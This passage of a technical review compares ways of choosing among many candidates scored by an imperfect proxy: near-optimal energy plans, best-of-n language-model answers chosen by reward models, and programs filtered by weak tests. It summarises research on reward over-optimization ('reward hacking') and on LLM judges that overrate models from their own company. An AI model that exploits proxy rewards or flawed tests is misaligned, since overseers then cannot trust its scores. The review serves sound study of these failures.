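They found the smallest and largest capacity that the cost margin allowed for each of eight groups of equipment, such as onshore wind or batteries, instead of using hop-skip-jump. With eight margins and three emission targets, this made 384 plans, which took an average of 6.5 hours each to compute. The table shows what some of the margins allow when emissions must be zero.

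| Cost margin ε | Extra cost (€ billion a year) | A change that the margin allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.2 | About 200 gigawatts (GW) more or less onshore wind |
| 1% | 2.5 | A third less solar capacity |
| 4% | 9.8 | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | 18.5 | No offshore wind |
| 10% | 24.6 | No solar panels |

Every plan within 10% of the lowest cost must include more than 500 GW of wind capacity, some hydrogen storage and some grid expansion. Planners can start on these before settling the rest. For example, a connection of up to 15 GW between northern and southern Germany remained worth building even in the plan that expanded the grid least.

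The changes in the table are alternatives, and a planner can't simply combine them. For example, every plan within the 10% margin uses at least one of the two kinds of wind power. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, warn that readers can easily misread such ranges as meaning that every value is available at once.

Plans at the ends of the ranges are also extreme, because each takes some technology to its limit. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*, therefore looked at the plans in between. They used a European model with a 95% cut in emissions and a 10% margin. In a linear model, any weighted average of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so they mapped the boundary of the near-optimal region with 244 optimization runs and drew 500,000 plans from inside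 it. Wind and solar capacity each varied by more than 1,000 GW. When they repeated the exercise with Neumann and Brown's method, they got 12 plans, all of which used the full 10% margin.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that capacities found in many of the sampled plans are more robust and more likely to be built. Lau and colleagues reply that how often a value appears among the alternatives doesn't indicate how likely it is in reality. The wind example supports Lau and colleagues. If a modeller samples evenly from the near-optimal range, the plans contain 25 TWh of offshore wind on average. If the modeller splits offshore wind into two types with the same cost and samples evenly again, the average rises to 33 TWh, although nothing about the region has changed.

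### Did Britain follow the cheapest path?

Planners can't measure the target in advance, but they can check afterwards whether a real system developed as a cost model would have predicted. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) does this for British electricity from 1990 to 2014. Trutnevyte gave her model the historical demand, fuel prices and construction costs, as far as records allowed, so that bad forecasts of them could not explain a mismatch. She then calculated the real system's cost from the same figures.

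The table shows how far the real system's cumulative cost exceeded the lowest possible cost. The discount rate sets how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. Trutnevyte also repeated the comparison 500 times at each rate, with varied inputs, to allow for gaps in the records.

| Discount rate | Excess cost by 2004 | Excess cost by 2014 | Range by 2014 with varied inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
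| 3.5% | 5% | 16% | 13–23% |
| 8% | 5% | 12% | 9–17% |

The main difference was that companies built many gas-fired power stations in the 1990s, while the model's plan used more coal and nuclear power. The government had just privatised the industry and wanted new competitors, which mostly built gas plants. The regulator let regional suppliers pass the cost on to customers, despite evidence that the new plants might be more expensive than those they replaced. The nuclear industry had debts and uncertain public support, and pollution rules discouraged new coal plants. After 2005, climate policy brought in renewable power, which the model's plan left out because it was more expensive.

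However, the model had information that nobody had in 1990, including the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after 2008. Britain therefore spent part of the extra money on things that the model omits, such as competition and lower emissions, and part because it didn't know the future. Only the first part supports the case for looking beyond the cheapest plan, and the test doesn't separate the two. Trutnevyte proposes comparing the result with that of a model that lacks this foresight. The test also doesn't show that the real path was better than the cheapest one, since nobody knows how people would have judged a Britain with more coal and nuclear power.

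Trutnevyte also generated 500 near-optimal paths for each set of inputs, and the range of their costs and emissions included the real values. For costs, this was almost guaranteed, because she had set the margin at the largest excess found in the comparison, 23% or 17% depending on the discount rate. A planner in 1990 could not have known these figures. A margin of 10%, the widest that Neumann and Brown used, would have excluded the real path at both discount rates in the main comparison.

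There is little evidence on how large ε should be. Earlier studies used values between 10% and 30%. In Swiss interviews, people said they would accept a system costing 30% more if it met other goals, but Trutnevyte cautions that such statements may not predict what people do. A wide margin also includes so many different plans that even if one resembles the future system, nobody can tell which. She therefore recommends using the alternatives to find limits, such as the least and most nuclear power that an affordable system could include.

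### Judgement in place of a check

In step 4 of the procedure, the planner now shows people descriptions of the plans and asks which they prefer. The checking budget k depends on how many plans those people can compare. Trutnevyte reduced 501 paths to the nine that differed most in installed capacity. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants in an earlier study found a large set of plans difficult to interpret.

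Lau and colleagues suggest letting people search for near-optimal plans themselves. A weighted average of near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so a computer can combine stored plans to meet a new request in seconds, without running the full model again. In their example, an environmental group asks how little prime farmland a plan could use, and a climate group asks for a limit on new gas plants. The two groups can combine their requests and see how each request affects the other.

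Judgement of this kind can account for goals that the cost model omits, but it is much less useful for finding engineering errors. Residents can say whether they would accept a power line, but not whether the system would get through an unusually long spell without wind. Pedersen and colleagues based all 500,000 of their plans on the weather and demand of 2011, which they chose as a worst case. As with the microgrid designs, variety among the plans gives little protection against a worse year.

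People's stated preferences are also a proxy. Lau and colleagues point out that these preferences can differ from the choices people actually make, and can change as people learn more. Someone who has never lived near a wind farm may be wrong about how much it would bother them, and so misjudge every plan that includes one nearby.

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, by Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), recommends testing explanations, since nobody can test a forecast in advance. In one of its examples, a model favoured combining nuclear plants with heat storage because the plants could store heat at midday, when solar power is cheap, and generate more electricity when demand is high. Engineers can test that explanation with other models or their own knowledge, without trusting the original model. But this tests only one part of a plan, and a plan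 may still turn out badly even if every part makes sense.

### Two criticisms and a partial answer

Elder and colleagues also list criticisms of MGA from earlier literature, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that a plan's being near-optimal does not show how well it meets goals the model omits. This is correct, because MGA searches for plans that are different, and a different plan can be worse in every respect. In the wind example, the half-and-half plan costs €500 million a year more than the cheapest one, and nothing in the model shows whether anyone would be better off.

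Another criticism is that the method does not "truly" explore structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what the model's equations should contain. The method can help when the model omits a goal, because the alternatives may differ in how well they meet it. But every alternative has to satisfy the same constraints, X, so if those are wrong, they all share the error. For instance, if the ports can't handle enough turbines for 50 TWh of offshore wind, the half-and-half plan is impossible, and the search won't reveal this.

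Elder and colleagues still credit the method with addressing one structural problem, which is that reporting a single optimum hides other plans that are almost as cheap. DeCarolis and colleagues say the alternatives can also represent errors in the cost estimates. For example, if offshore wind turned out a sixth cheaper than expected, the half-and-half plan would cost no more than the all-onshore one. This argument doesn't cover errors in the weather data or in the demand that every plan must meet.

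Bergup and colleagues address the first criticism by bringing people's values into the search. They tested their method on plans for supplying Ruhr University Bochum, a German campus that uses about as much energy as 12,000 households:

1. They interviewed eleven stakeholders from different parts of the institution about their goals, and defined measurable attributes for each goal.
2. They estimated how much each component of the energy system, such as a technology, contributes to each attribute. These estimates guided the search toward plans that differ in ways the stakeholders care about, and it produced 691 plans.
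3. They asked the stakeholders how they would trade one goal against another, and used the answers to rank the plans for each of them.

The ranking shows where people agree and disagree. In the wind example, suppose one resident would pay €8 million for each TWh moved offshore and another would pay €12 million. Moving a TWh costs €10 million, so the first resident prefers the all-onshore plan and the second prefers the half-and-half plan. Both plans are within the margin, and the choice between them depends on whose values count.

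In effect, Bergup and colleagues measure the distance between plans by the omitted part of the target instead of by technology. Two plans with different equipment no longer count as diverse if stakeholders would see no difference between them. Each plan also gets a score for the omitted goals, which ordinary MGA doesn't provide. But these scores are predictions built from separate estimates for each component, so they may miss the effects of combinations, such as a wind farm and a power line beside the same village. The scores also cover only goals that someone mentioned in an interview. The second criticism still applies, because all 691 plans come from the same energy model.

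## Language-model answers chosen by a learned reward

Developers can get better answers from a language model without retraining it by having it write several and keeping one. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. The reward model is the proxy. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, usually on the assumption that someone prefers answer a to answer b with probability

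1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. If a scores 2 points more than b, about 88% of people should prefer a.

Best-of-n generates many candidates but checks none of them on the target, so it is proxy-only selection, with n setting the strength of the search. Checking is easier here than for national energy plans, since a person can often read an answer and look up its claims in minutes. But an assistant may have to answer millions of prompts, and nobody can read several answers to each. Lambert, in a course on training from human feedback, explains that a flawed reward model may give high scores to long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, or to rare words repeated in a way that triggers quirks left over from its training.

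### True quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Paying people to compare so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the large one.

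As n grew, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. They fitted the large model's average score, relative to that of an unselected answer, with

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n).

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection moves the answers from the language model's ordinary output. It grows roughly with the logarithm of n. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and the peak is higher when that model is larger or has more training data. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

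True quality R peaks at d = α / (2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak is R = 1, reached when n is about 147. Ten answers give 0.83, and 60,000 give 0.66.

Independent normal errors can't cause such a fall, because a harder search would then always raise expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and a hard search then finds answers so long that extra length no longer helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

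The experiment's main weakness is that it used another model's score as the "true" quality. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. If the large model, like the small one, overrates confident wrong answers, the real loss will be greater than the measured one. The experiment also leaves out mistakes in the human comparisons, such as preferring an answer that only looks correct.

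### One turning point or several

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, asked when this rise and fall is inevitable. They replaced each proxy score with its rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer the language model might give to 1 for the highest. The rank of the highest-scoring of n random answers then has probability density n × u^(n−1).

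When n increases slightly, answers ranked above e^(−1/n) become more likely to win and all others become less likely. This threshold is 0.37 for n = 1, 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. Increasing n therefore helps as long as the answers that become more likely are, on average, truly better than those that become less likely.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that expected true reward (the average value on the target) either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded and never negative, and that stronger selection steadily shifts probability toward higher-ranked answers, as best-of-n does. They distinguish four cases by how true reward changes with proxy rank at the top and bottom of the ranking.

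| True reward near the bottom | True reward near the top | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| rises with rank | rises with rank | keeps helping |
| rises with rank | falls with rank | helps, then harms ("reward hacking") |
| falls with rank | rises with rank | harms, then helps ("reward grokking") |
| falls with rank | falls with rank | harms from the start |

The theorem is too strong as printed. Suppose true reward is 1 for answers ranked between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.995, and 0 for all others. This meets the theorem's conditions, but expected true reward rises to 0.12 at n = 2, falls to 0.05 at n = 9, rises to 0.25 at about n = 138 and then falls again. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n.

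The conclusion holds if true reward has a single peak across the proxy ranking. That is plausible for a reward model that is informative over most of its range and fails only at the top. Even then, the table can be misleading if the peak lies low in the ranking, because best-of-n can't select less strongly than n = 1, and true reward falls as n increases from there. If there may be several peaks, a developer should test a wide range of n instead of stopping at the first decline.

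### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also generates n answers but picks one at random, with a preference for high scores. It picks answer i with probability

e^(λrᵢ) / Σ e^(λrⱼ),

where rᵢ is the answer's proxy score and the sum covers all n answers. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method and showed that, as n grows, the probability of each answer approaches its original probability multiplied by e^(λr) and rescaled. This is reward-proportional sampling weighted by the language model's original probabilities. Soft best-of-n approximates this distribution using only samples, whereas a GFlowNet has to be trained to sample from one like it.

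For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most sinh²(λ/2) / n. With 100 answers, this bound is 0.13 at λ = 4 but 55 at λ = 10, which is too large to be useful. Strong selection therefore needs many more answers to guarantee a good approximation.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a related method, Best-of-Poisson, whose only setting is μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the reward is the proxy rank, the resulting distribution is almost the same as the ideal weighted distribution. At equal expected proxy reward, the two distributions' KL divergences from the original model differ by at most 0.007.

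That ideal distribution also maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is the usual aim of training with human feedback. Best-of-Poisson therefore lets a developer try different strengths of training without training a new model for each. It relies on the same reward model as the training, so it has the same weakness.

### Setting the strength with true labels

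All of these methods need someone to decide how strongly to trust the proxy. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a set of true scores to make that decision once:

1. Collect answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. The true scores may come from people or from a slower, more accurate model.
2. Convert the proxy scores to ranks.
3. For a given setting, weight each true score by how likely that setting is to select an answer of that rank. The weighted average estimates the setting's expected true reward.
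4. Find the setting at which this average stops rising.

The developer then uses that setting for all later prompts, with no further true scores.

In the paper's simplest example, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that it peaks at 1 for answers ranked about 0.92. The formula for best-of-n gives these averages:

| Answers generated, n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
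| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

HedgeTune finds the peak, at 12 or 13 answers. A developer could also use the true scores to find where in the ranking the best answers lie, and pick from there. If the model writes 100 answers and the developer always takes the eighth-highest, expected true reward is 0.94, because that answer's rank is usually close to 0.92. Changing n can't achieve this, because best-of-n always takes the top answer.

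Both uses of the labels require enough labeled answers near the top. At n = 100, half of the winners rank above 0.993, and a random sample of 1,000 labeled answers would include only about seven in that range. It makes sense to label a larger share of the high-ranking answers and correct for this when computing the averages.

In the first of two experiments testing their methods, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the truth and made a proxy that agreed with them, except that it reversed the order of the best summaries. A method succeeded if the summary it chose beat a random one by at least 10%. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ did about 10% better than best-of-n from roughly n = 50 upward. This shows that the method works on the failure it was designed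 for, but gives little evidence of how often reward models fail that way.

The second experiment used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by another reward model. In some cases, a quarter of the labels were deliberately altered. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where true reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ found the peak. When a proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy. The single-peak guarantee does not cover soft best-of-n, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability when HedgeTune tunes it.

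In an outside test, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft selection to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and found a smaller improvement, which it calls modest. The test used 75 candidates, four degrees of softness and 60 cases, each repeated ten times. No setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations for every type of error.

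Other methods try to limit over-optimization without true labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unfamiliar to the reward model, and reports that quality kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell. This should help with extremal errors but not with errors on familiar kinds of answer. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a variant of best-of-n that provably removes reward hacking, but notes that the variant may be too conservative in practice.

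*Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy the upper tail of the proxy scores is and uses the estimate to choose between bold and cautious selection. Like any method based only on proxy scores, it can't distinguish excellent answers from answers that score high because of large proxy errors.

### Three uses for the same labels

Suppose a team can pay for 10,000 human judgements. It could use them to calibrate n or λ, add them to the reward model's training data, or check the ten highest-scoring answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Direct checks help only the prompts that receive them, whereas calibration and training benefit every later prompt, so direct checks suit an important report better than everyday chat.

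The three uses also correct different errors. In the normal model used earlier, calibrating n doesn't help, because a larger n never hurts. But with 1,000 answers and ρ = 0.5, directly checking the top ten raises the expected true value from 1.62 to 2.68 if the answers' errors are independent, or to 1.83 if they are correlated at 0.9.

Without checking, the team would have to improve the reward model to ρ = 0.83 to reach 2.68, but only to ρ = 0.56 to reach 1.83. So when the leading answers share most of their errors, a slightly better reward model helps as much as ten checks on every prompt.

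The methods rank differently in the example with the peak at rank 0.92. With 100 answers, calibrating n raises expected true reward from 0.27 to 0.68. Checking the top three gives about 0.64, because all three usually lie beyond the peak. Checking the first, fourth and eighth gives at least 0.94. However, the example assumes that true reward depends only on proxy rank, which makes a good answer's place in the ranking predictable. In practice, answers with the same rank differ in quality, and only a direct check can show which is better.

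Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to comparing calibration with a better reward model. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For each of ten reward models, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward. This peak followed a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the line explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward models. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain.

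Returns from additional comparisons diminish quickly. Under the √(log M) fit, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of going to 300,000. The same pattern appeared with larger reward models, with soft selection, and when the simulated judges were inconsistent enough to change a third of the labels.

Their theory explains why n and the number of labels should grow together. In a model with independent, normally distributed rewards, the gain over an average answer is at most

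σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, the developer is selecting too weakly to use what the reward model has learned. If the logarithm is smaller, stronger selection can't raise the limit and may lead to over-optimization. For best-of-n, K grows like log n, so n should increase roughly in proportion to M.

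This doesn't settle how to divide a fixed number of labels between training and choosing n. To find the best n, Aouad and colleagues used true scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in total, which they did not count as labels. A team with 10,000 labels would have to hold some back from training to choose n, and Aouad and colleagues did not test how many. Khalaf and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and tuned the selection, but they did not compare the two uses with the same number of labels.

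Research on direct checks mostly compares ways of checking. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) uses a reward model to rank answers and a more resource-intensive verifier to check the top ones, generating more answers as needed. With the same average resources as this adaptive method, the best plan with fixed numbers of answers and checks succeeded in only 74.4% of trials in one setting and 88% in another. This fits the robots' results, where each trial helped decide the next.

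*Best-of-Evidence* (2026) checks individual claims instead of whole answers and prioritizes checks that could change which answer is chosen. If the two leading answers to a medical question agree on the drug but differ on the dose, only checking the dose can help choose between them. Without any checks, the method reduces to best-of-n. Checking claims could get more use out of human labels, but it may miss faults that no single claim contains, such as an important omission.

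No published experiment appears to have compared the final answers when calibration, reward-model training and direct checks each get the same number of human labels. Such a test would also have to specify how many prompts the system will serve, because calibration and training require fewer labels per prompt as use grows.

### Do the answers really differ?

Direct checks help most when the leading answers don't share errors. But the answers to a prompt all come from the same language model, whose training may have reduced their variety. Suppose a model can approach a problem in three ways, which it uses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If the first approach earns enough extra reward in training to multiply its odds by 7.4, the model will use it 88% of the time. The probability that ten answers all take the same approach then rises from 0.1% to 28%.

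*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. The loss of variety was worse in models trained on human feedback, and changing the sampling temperature or the prompt did not solve it. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

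A developer could instead collect answers from several models. Kim and colleagues tested how independent such answers are. They analysed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

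| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause makes little difference to someone choosing which answers to check, because checking two models that give the same wrong answer uses two checks on one mistake.

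Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and other features. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 14 percentage points more of their joint errors than an average pair. Sharing a developer adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer adds 7 points and sharing a base architecture adds 8, more than the 5 points from higher accuracy. Choosing models from different companies therefore provides some variety, but less than one would expect from the number of companies.

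Shared errors also weaken checks by another model. Kim and colleagues used the leading models to judge the others and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. When judge and candidate made the same mistake, the judge marked the wrong answer as correct. The overstatement was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions that only the stronger model got right.

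*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model to compare answers in pairs and concentrates on the most promising ones. Comparing every pair of N answers takes about N²/2 comparisons, while comparing each answer with only k leading ones takes roughly N × k. For 100 answers and k = 5, that is 500 comparisons instead of 4,950. Making fewer comparisons allows the leading answers to be compared more carefully, but the result is still a second proxy score. To find out whether this score can replace a true check, a developer needs some human labels for answers that both the reward model and the verifier rated highly.

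A useful distance measure would compare what the answers claim or conclude. Ten answers that recommend the same treatment in different words will probably all be right or all be wrong. A developer could group answers by conclusion and check the highest-scoring answer in each group, as drug chemists do with clusters of molecules. Differences in clarity or completeness among answers with the same conclusion may not justify extra checks.

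### Averaging several reward models

Reward-model ensembles face the same problem of shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 finding, that ensembles reduce over-optimization without removing it, follows from how averages work. If m reward models have equally large errors and every pair's errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error is that of a single model multiplied by

r + (1 − r)/m.

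Adding reward models shrinks the second term toward zero and leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the effect on the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers if each model alone has a correlation of 0.5 with the target.

| Reward models averaged, m | Expected true value, r = 0 | Expected true value, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 2.56 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 3.02 | 2.02 |
| no limit | 3.24 | 2.05 |

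(In standard deviations above the mean, in the normal model.)

With r = 0.5, five reward models give about three quarters of the largest improvement that any number of them could give. True value keeps rising with n in this model, so the model doesn't show over-optimization. But if every member of an ensemble overrates long answers, averaging doesn't remove that error, and a hard enough search will find those answers. The late collapse with the panel of evaluators described earlier fits this explanation.

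Later work has tried giving the ensemble members unequal weights. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 reward models and language-model judges. The paper compares Weaver with the single best reward model and with a plain ensemble of the top ten, on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions that have known answers. Weighting can reduce the influence of members that are weak or that repeat one another's errors, but it can't correct an error that all 33 make.

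## Programs checked by tests that can be wrong

Developers write tests that give a program an input and compare its output with the correct one. A computer can run most tests in seconds, so a search can check thousands of candidates without human judgement. But the target is a program that works on every input it will receive, and tests cover only some of those inputs, so a wrong program can pass them all. The calculations so far have treated checks as exact or slightly noisy, but when the candidates are programs, errors in the check can determine the result.

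### AlphaCode

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, applied the procedure to programming contests. A contest problem comes with a description and one or two example tests. Competitors submit programs to a server, which runs them on many hidden tests. AlphaCode works as follows:

1. A language model writes up to a million programs for each problem, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt make the programs more varied.
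2. The system runs them on the example tests and discards those that fail, which removes about 99%.
3. It runs the remaining programs on new inputs written by a second model, and groups those that give the same outputs.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten.

The example tests are the proxy, the hidden tests are the check, and k = 10. A program either passes or fails the example tests, so thousands of candidates can tie for the best score. Choosing varied programs from that group doesn't lower the proxy score, so any reduction in shared errors is a gain. The distance measure is whether two programs behave differently, so programs with different code but the same outputs count as the same candidate.

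In ten contests on the Codeforces website, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3% of participants. The table compares picking at random from the programs that passed the example tests with picking one from each group. For each method, it gives the share of problems that a model with a billion parameters solved within ten submissions.

| Programs written per problem | Random picks | One from each group |
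|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% |

Grouping made no difference at 1,000 programs, probably because there was little to choose from. About 0.6% of this model's programs passed the example tests, which is six in 1,000 but nearly 6,000 in a million. (The largest model did gain 4.1 percentage points at 1,000 on the same problems, but only 0.8 on a second set.)

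The gain at a million programs may not come from variety alone. Suppose that 6,000 programs pass the example tests and 60 of them are correct. Ten random picks would include a correct one only about 10% of the time. But the 60 correct programs behave alike and form one group, while the wrong ones fail in different ways and fall into many groups. Submitting one program from each of the ten largest groups will include a correct one if no more than nine wrong groups are larger than the correct group. Starting with the largest group treats agreement as evidence of correctness, and moving on to other groups protects against a mistake that many programs share. Li and colleagues say this order worked best, but their comparison with random picks doesn't separate the two effects.

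### Searches that learn from scores

AlphaCode writes all its programs before it submits any. Many current systems instead use the scores of earlier programs to write better ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from Google DeepMind. The system gives language models some of the better programs found so far, and the models propose changes. An evaluator supplied by the user scores the results, and a database stores them for later rounds. The database's design draws partly on MAP-Elites, the method that filled the walking robot's map, to keep the search from narrowing to one kind of program.

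A full evaluation may take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run easy tests first. If a one-minute test eliminates 90 of every 100 programs, the search needs ten full evaluations instead of 100. But the easy test is a proxy, so it can wrongly eliminate a good program, which then never gets a full evaluation.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had been the best known for 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. The check on such problems can be almost free of error. For the matrices, the evaluator rounds every coefficient to a whole or half number before testing the method, so a method that is only approximately right can't pass.

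Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and noticed that occasionally mixing in cheaper, weaker language models sometimes gave better results than using only the most capable ones. They suggest that the weaker models' ideas are worse on average but add variety. However, the cheap model alone failed to find the most elaborate constructions on a harder problem.

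*LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) puts more weight on variety. LEVI first asks a model for a series of programs, each different from the previous ones. It keeps even the poor ones, because they may lead to kinds of program that small changes to a good one would never reach. A small model then makes about 90% of the changes. At intervals, LEVI gives a larger model strong programs from well-separated parts of the database, and the larger model proposes one of a different kind.

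LEVI can also replace a large set of test examples with a small one, a feature that Tanveer used mainly for improving prompts. It adds examples one at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

0.5 × R + 0.5 × A − 0.15 × C.

R measures how well the small set reproduces the full set's ranking of candidates, A measures how widely the candidates' scores differ on the chosen examples, and C is the new example's correlation with those already chosen. C applies the idea of diversity to the tests instead of the candidates, since an example that ranks candidates just as the others do adds little information.

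LEVI got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks. It spent $4.50 on most tasks and $12.50 on one, while the published runs of rival systems cost $15 to $30. Those runs used different models as well as different databases, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety contributed.

### How a few wrong passes outnumber the right ones

Suppose that a share p of all candidates is correct, that every correct candidate passes the tests, and that a share f of the wrong ones passes too. A candidate that passes is then correct with probability

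p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, then out of 10,000 candidates, 100 are correct and pass, and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones also pass. Only about a third of the passing candidates are correct, even though the tests reject 98% of the wrong ones. With a million candidates, 10,000 correct ones and 19,800 wrong ones pass, so the proportion is the same.

| Share of candidates correct, p | f = 0.1 | f = 0.02 | f = 0.001 |
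|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 34% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 50% |

(Probability that a passing candidate is correct.)

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but the first to pass is no more likely to be correct. If 1% of candidates are correct (p = 0.01) and 2% of wrong ones pass the tests (f = 0.02), ten candidates yield a correct program 9% of the time, a wrong one 17% of the time, and no passing program the rest of the time. With 100 candidates, the first two figures rise to 32% and 63%. To be 90% sure that a passing program is correct at the same p, a developer would need tests that pass no more than about one wrong program in 900. Using the original tests but a better generator, with p = 0.1, would make a passing program 85% likely to be correct.

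Figures like these occur in practice. Li and colleagues read one passing program for each of 50 problems that their model had solved according to the original tests, and found that 62% of the programs were wrong. (This is the share of passing programs that are wrong, which papers often call the false positive rate. It is not f.) They then made extra tests by altering existing inputs, keeping an altered input only if 30 correct programs agreed on the output, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The share fell to 4%, but that is only two programs in 50, so the true figure could be as high as 14%. Another 42% of the programs gave right answers but ran too slowly.

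### Repeated sampling with weak tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early empirical study of this limit. Language models wrote up to 1,000 programs for each of many short tasks. The study checked them with the tasks' ordinary tests and treated a much larger set of tests as the truth. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, as the formula predicts for a small p. For several models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no number of attempts would let those models catch up.

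Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as +1, a wrong one that passed the tests as −c, and no program as zero. A passing program is then worth using only if its probability of being correct is above c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they analysed, even if attempts cost nothing. With a higher c, the best number could be zero.

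The share of wrong programs among those accepted rose with the number of attempts, in apparent contradiction to the formula, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose f = 0.02, half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.001. After one attempt per task, nearly all the accepted programs are for easy tasks, and 6% of all accepted programs are wrong. After 100 attempts, every easy task and 88% of the hard ones have an accepted program, but nearly all the programs for hard tasks are wrong, which raises the overall share of wrong programs to 46%. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) describes the same effect in collecting training data, where heavy sampling lets in wrong solutions to hard problems that lighter sampling would have left out. A developer can limit the effect by giving up on a task after a few failures.

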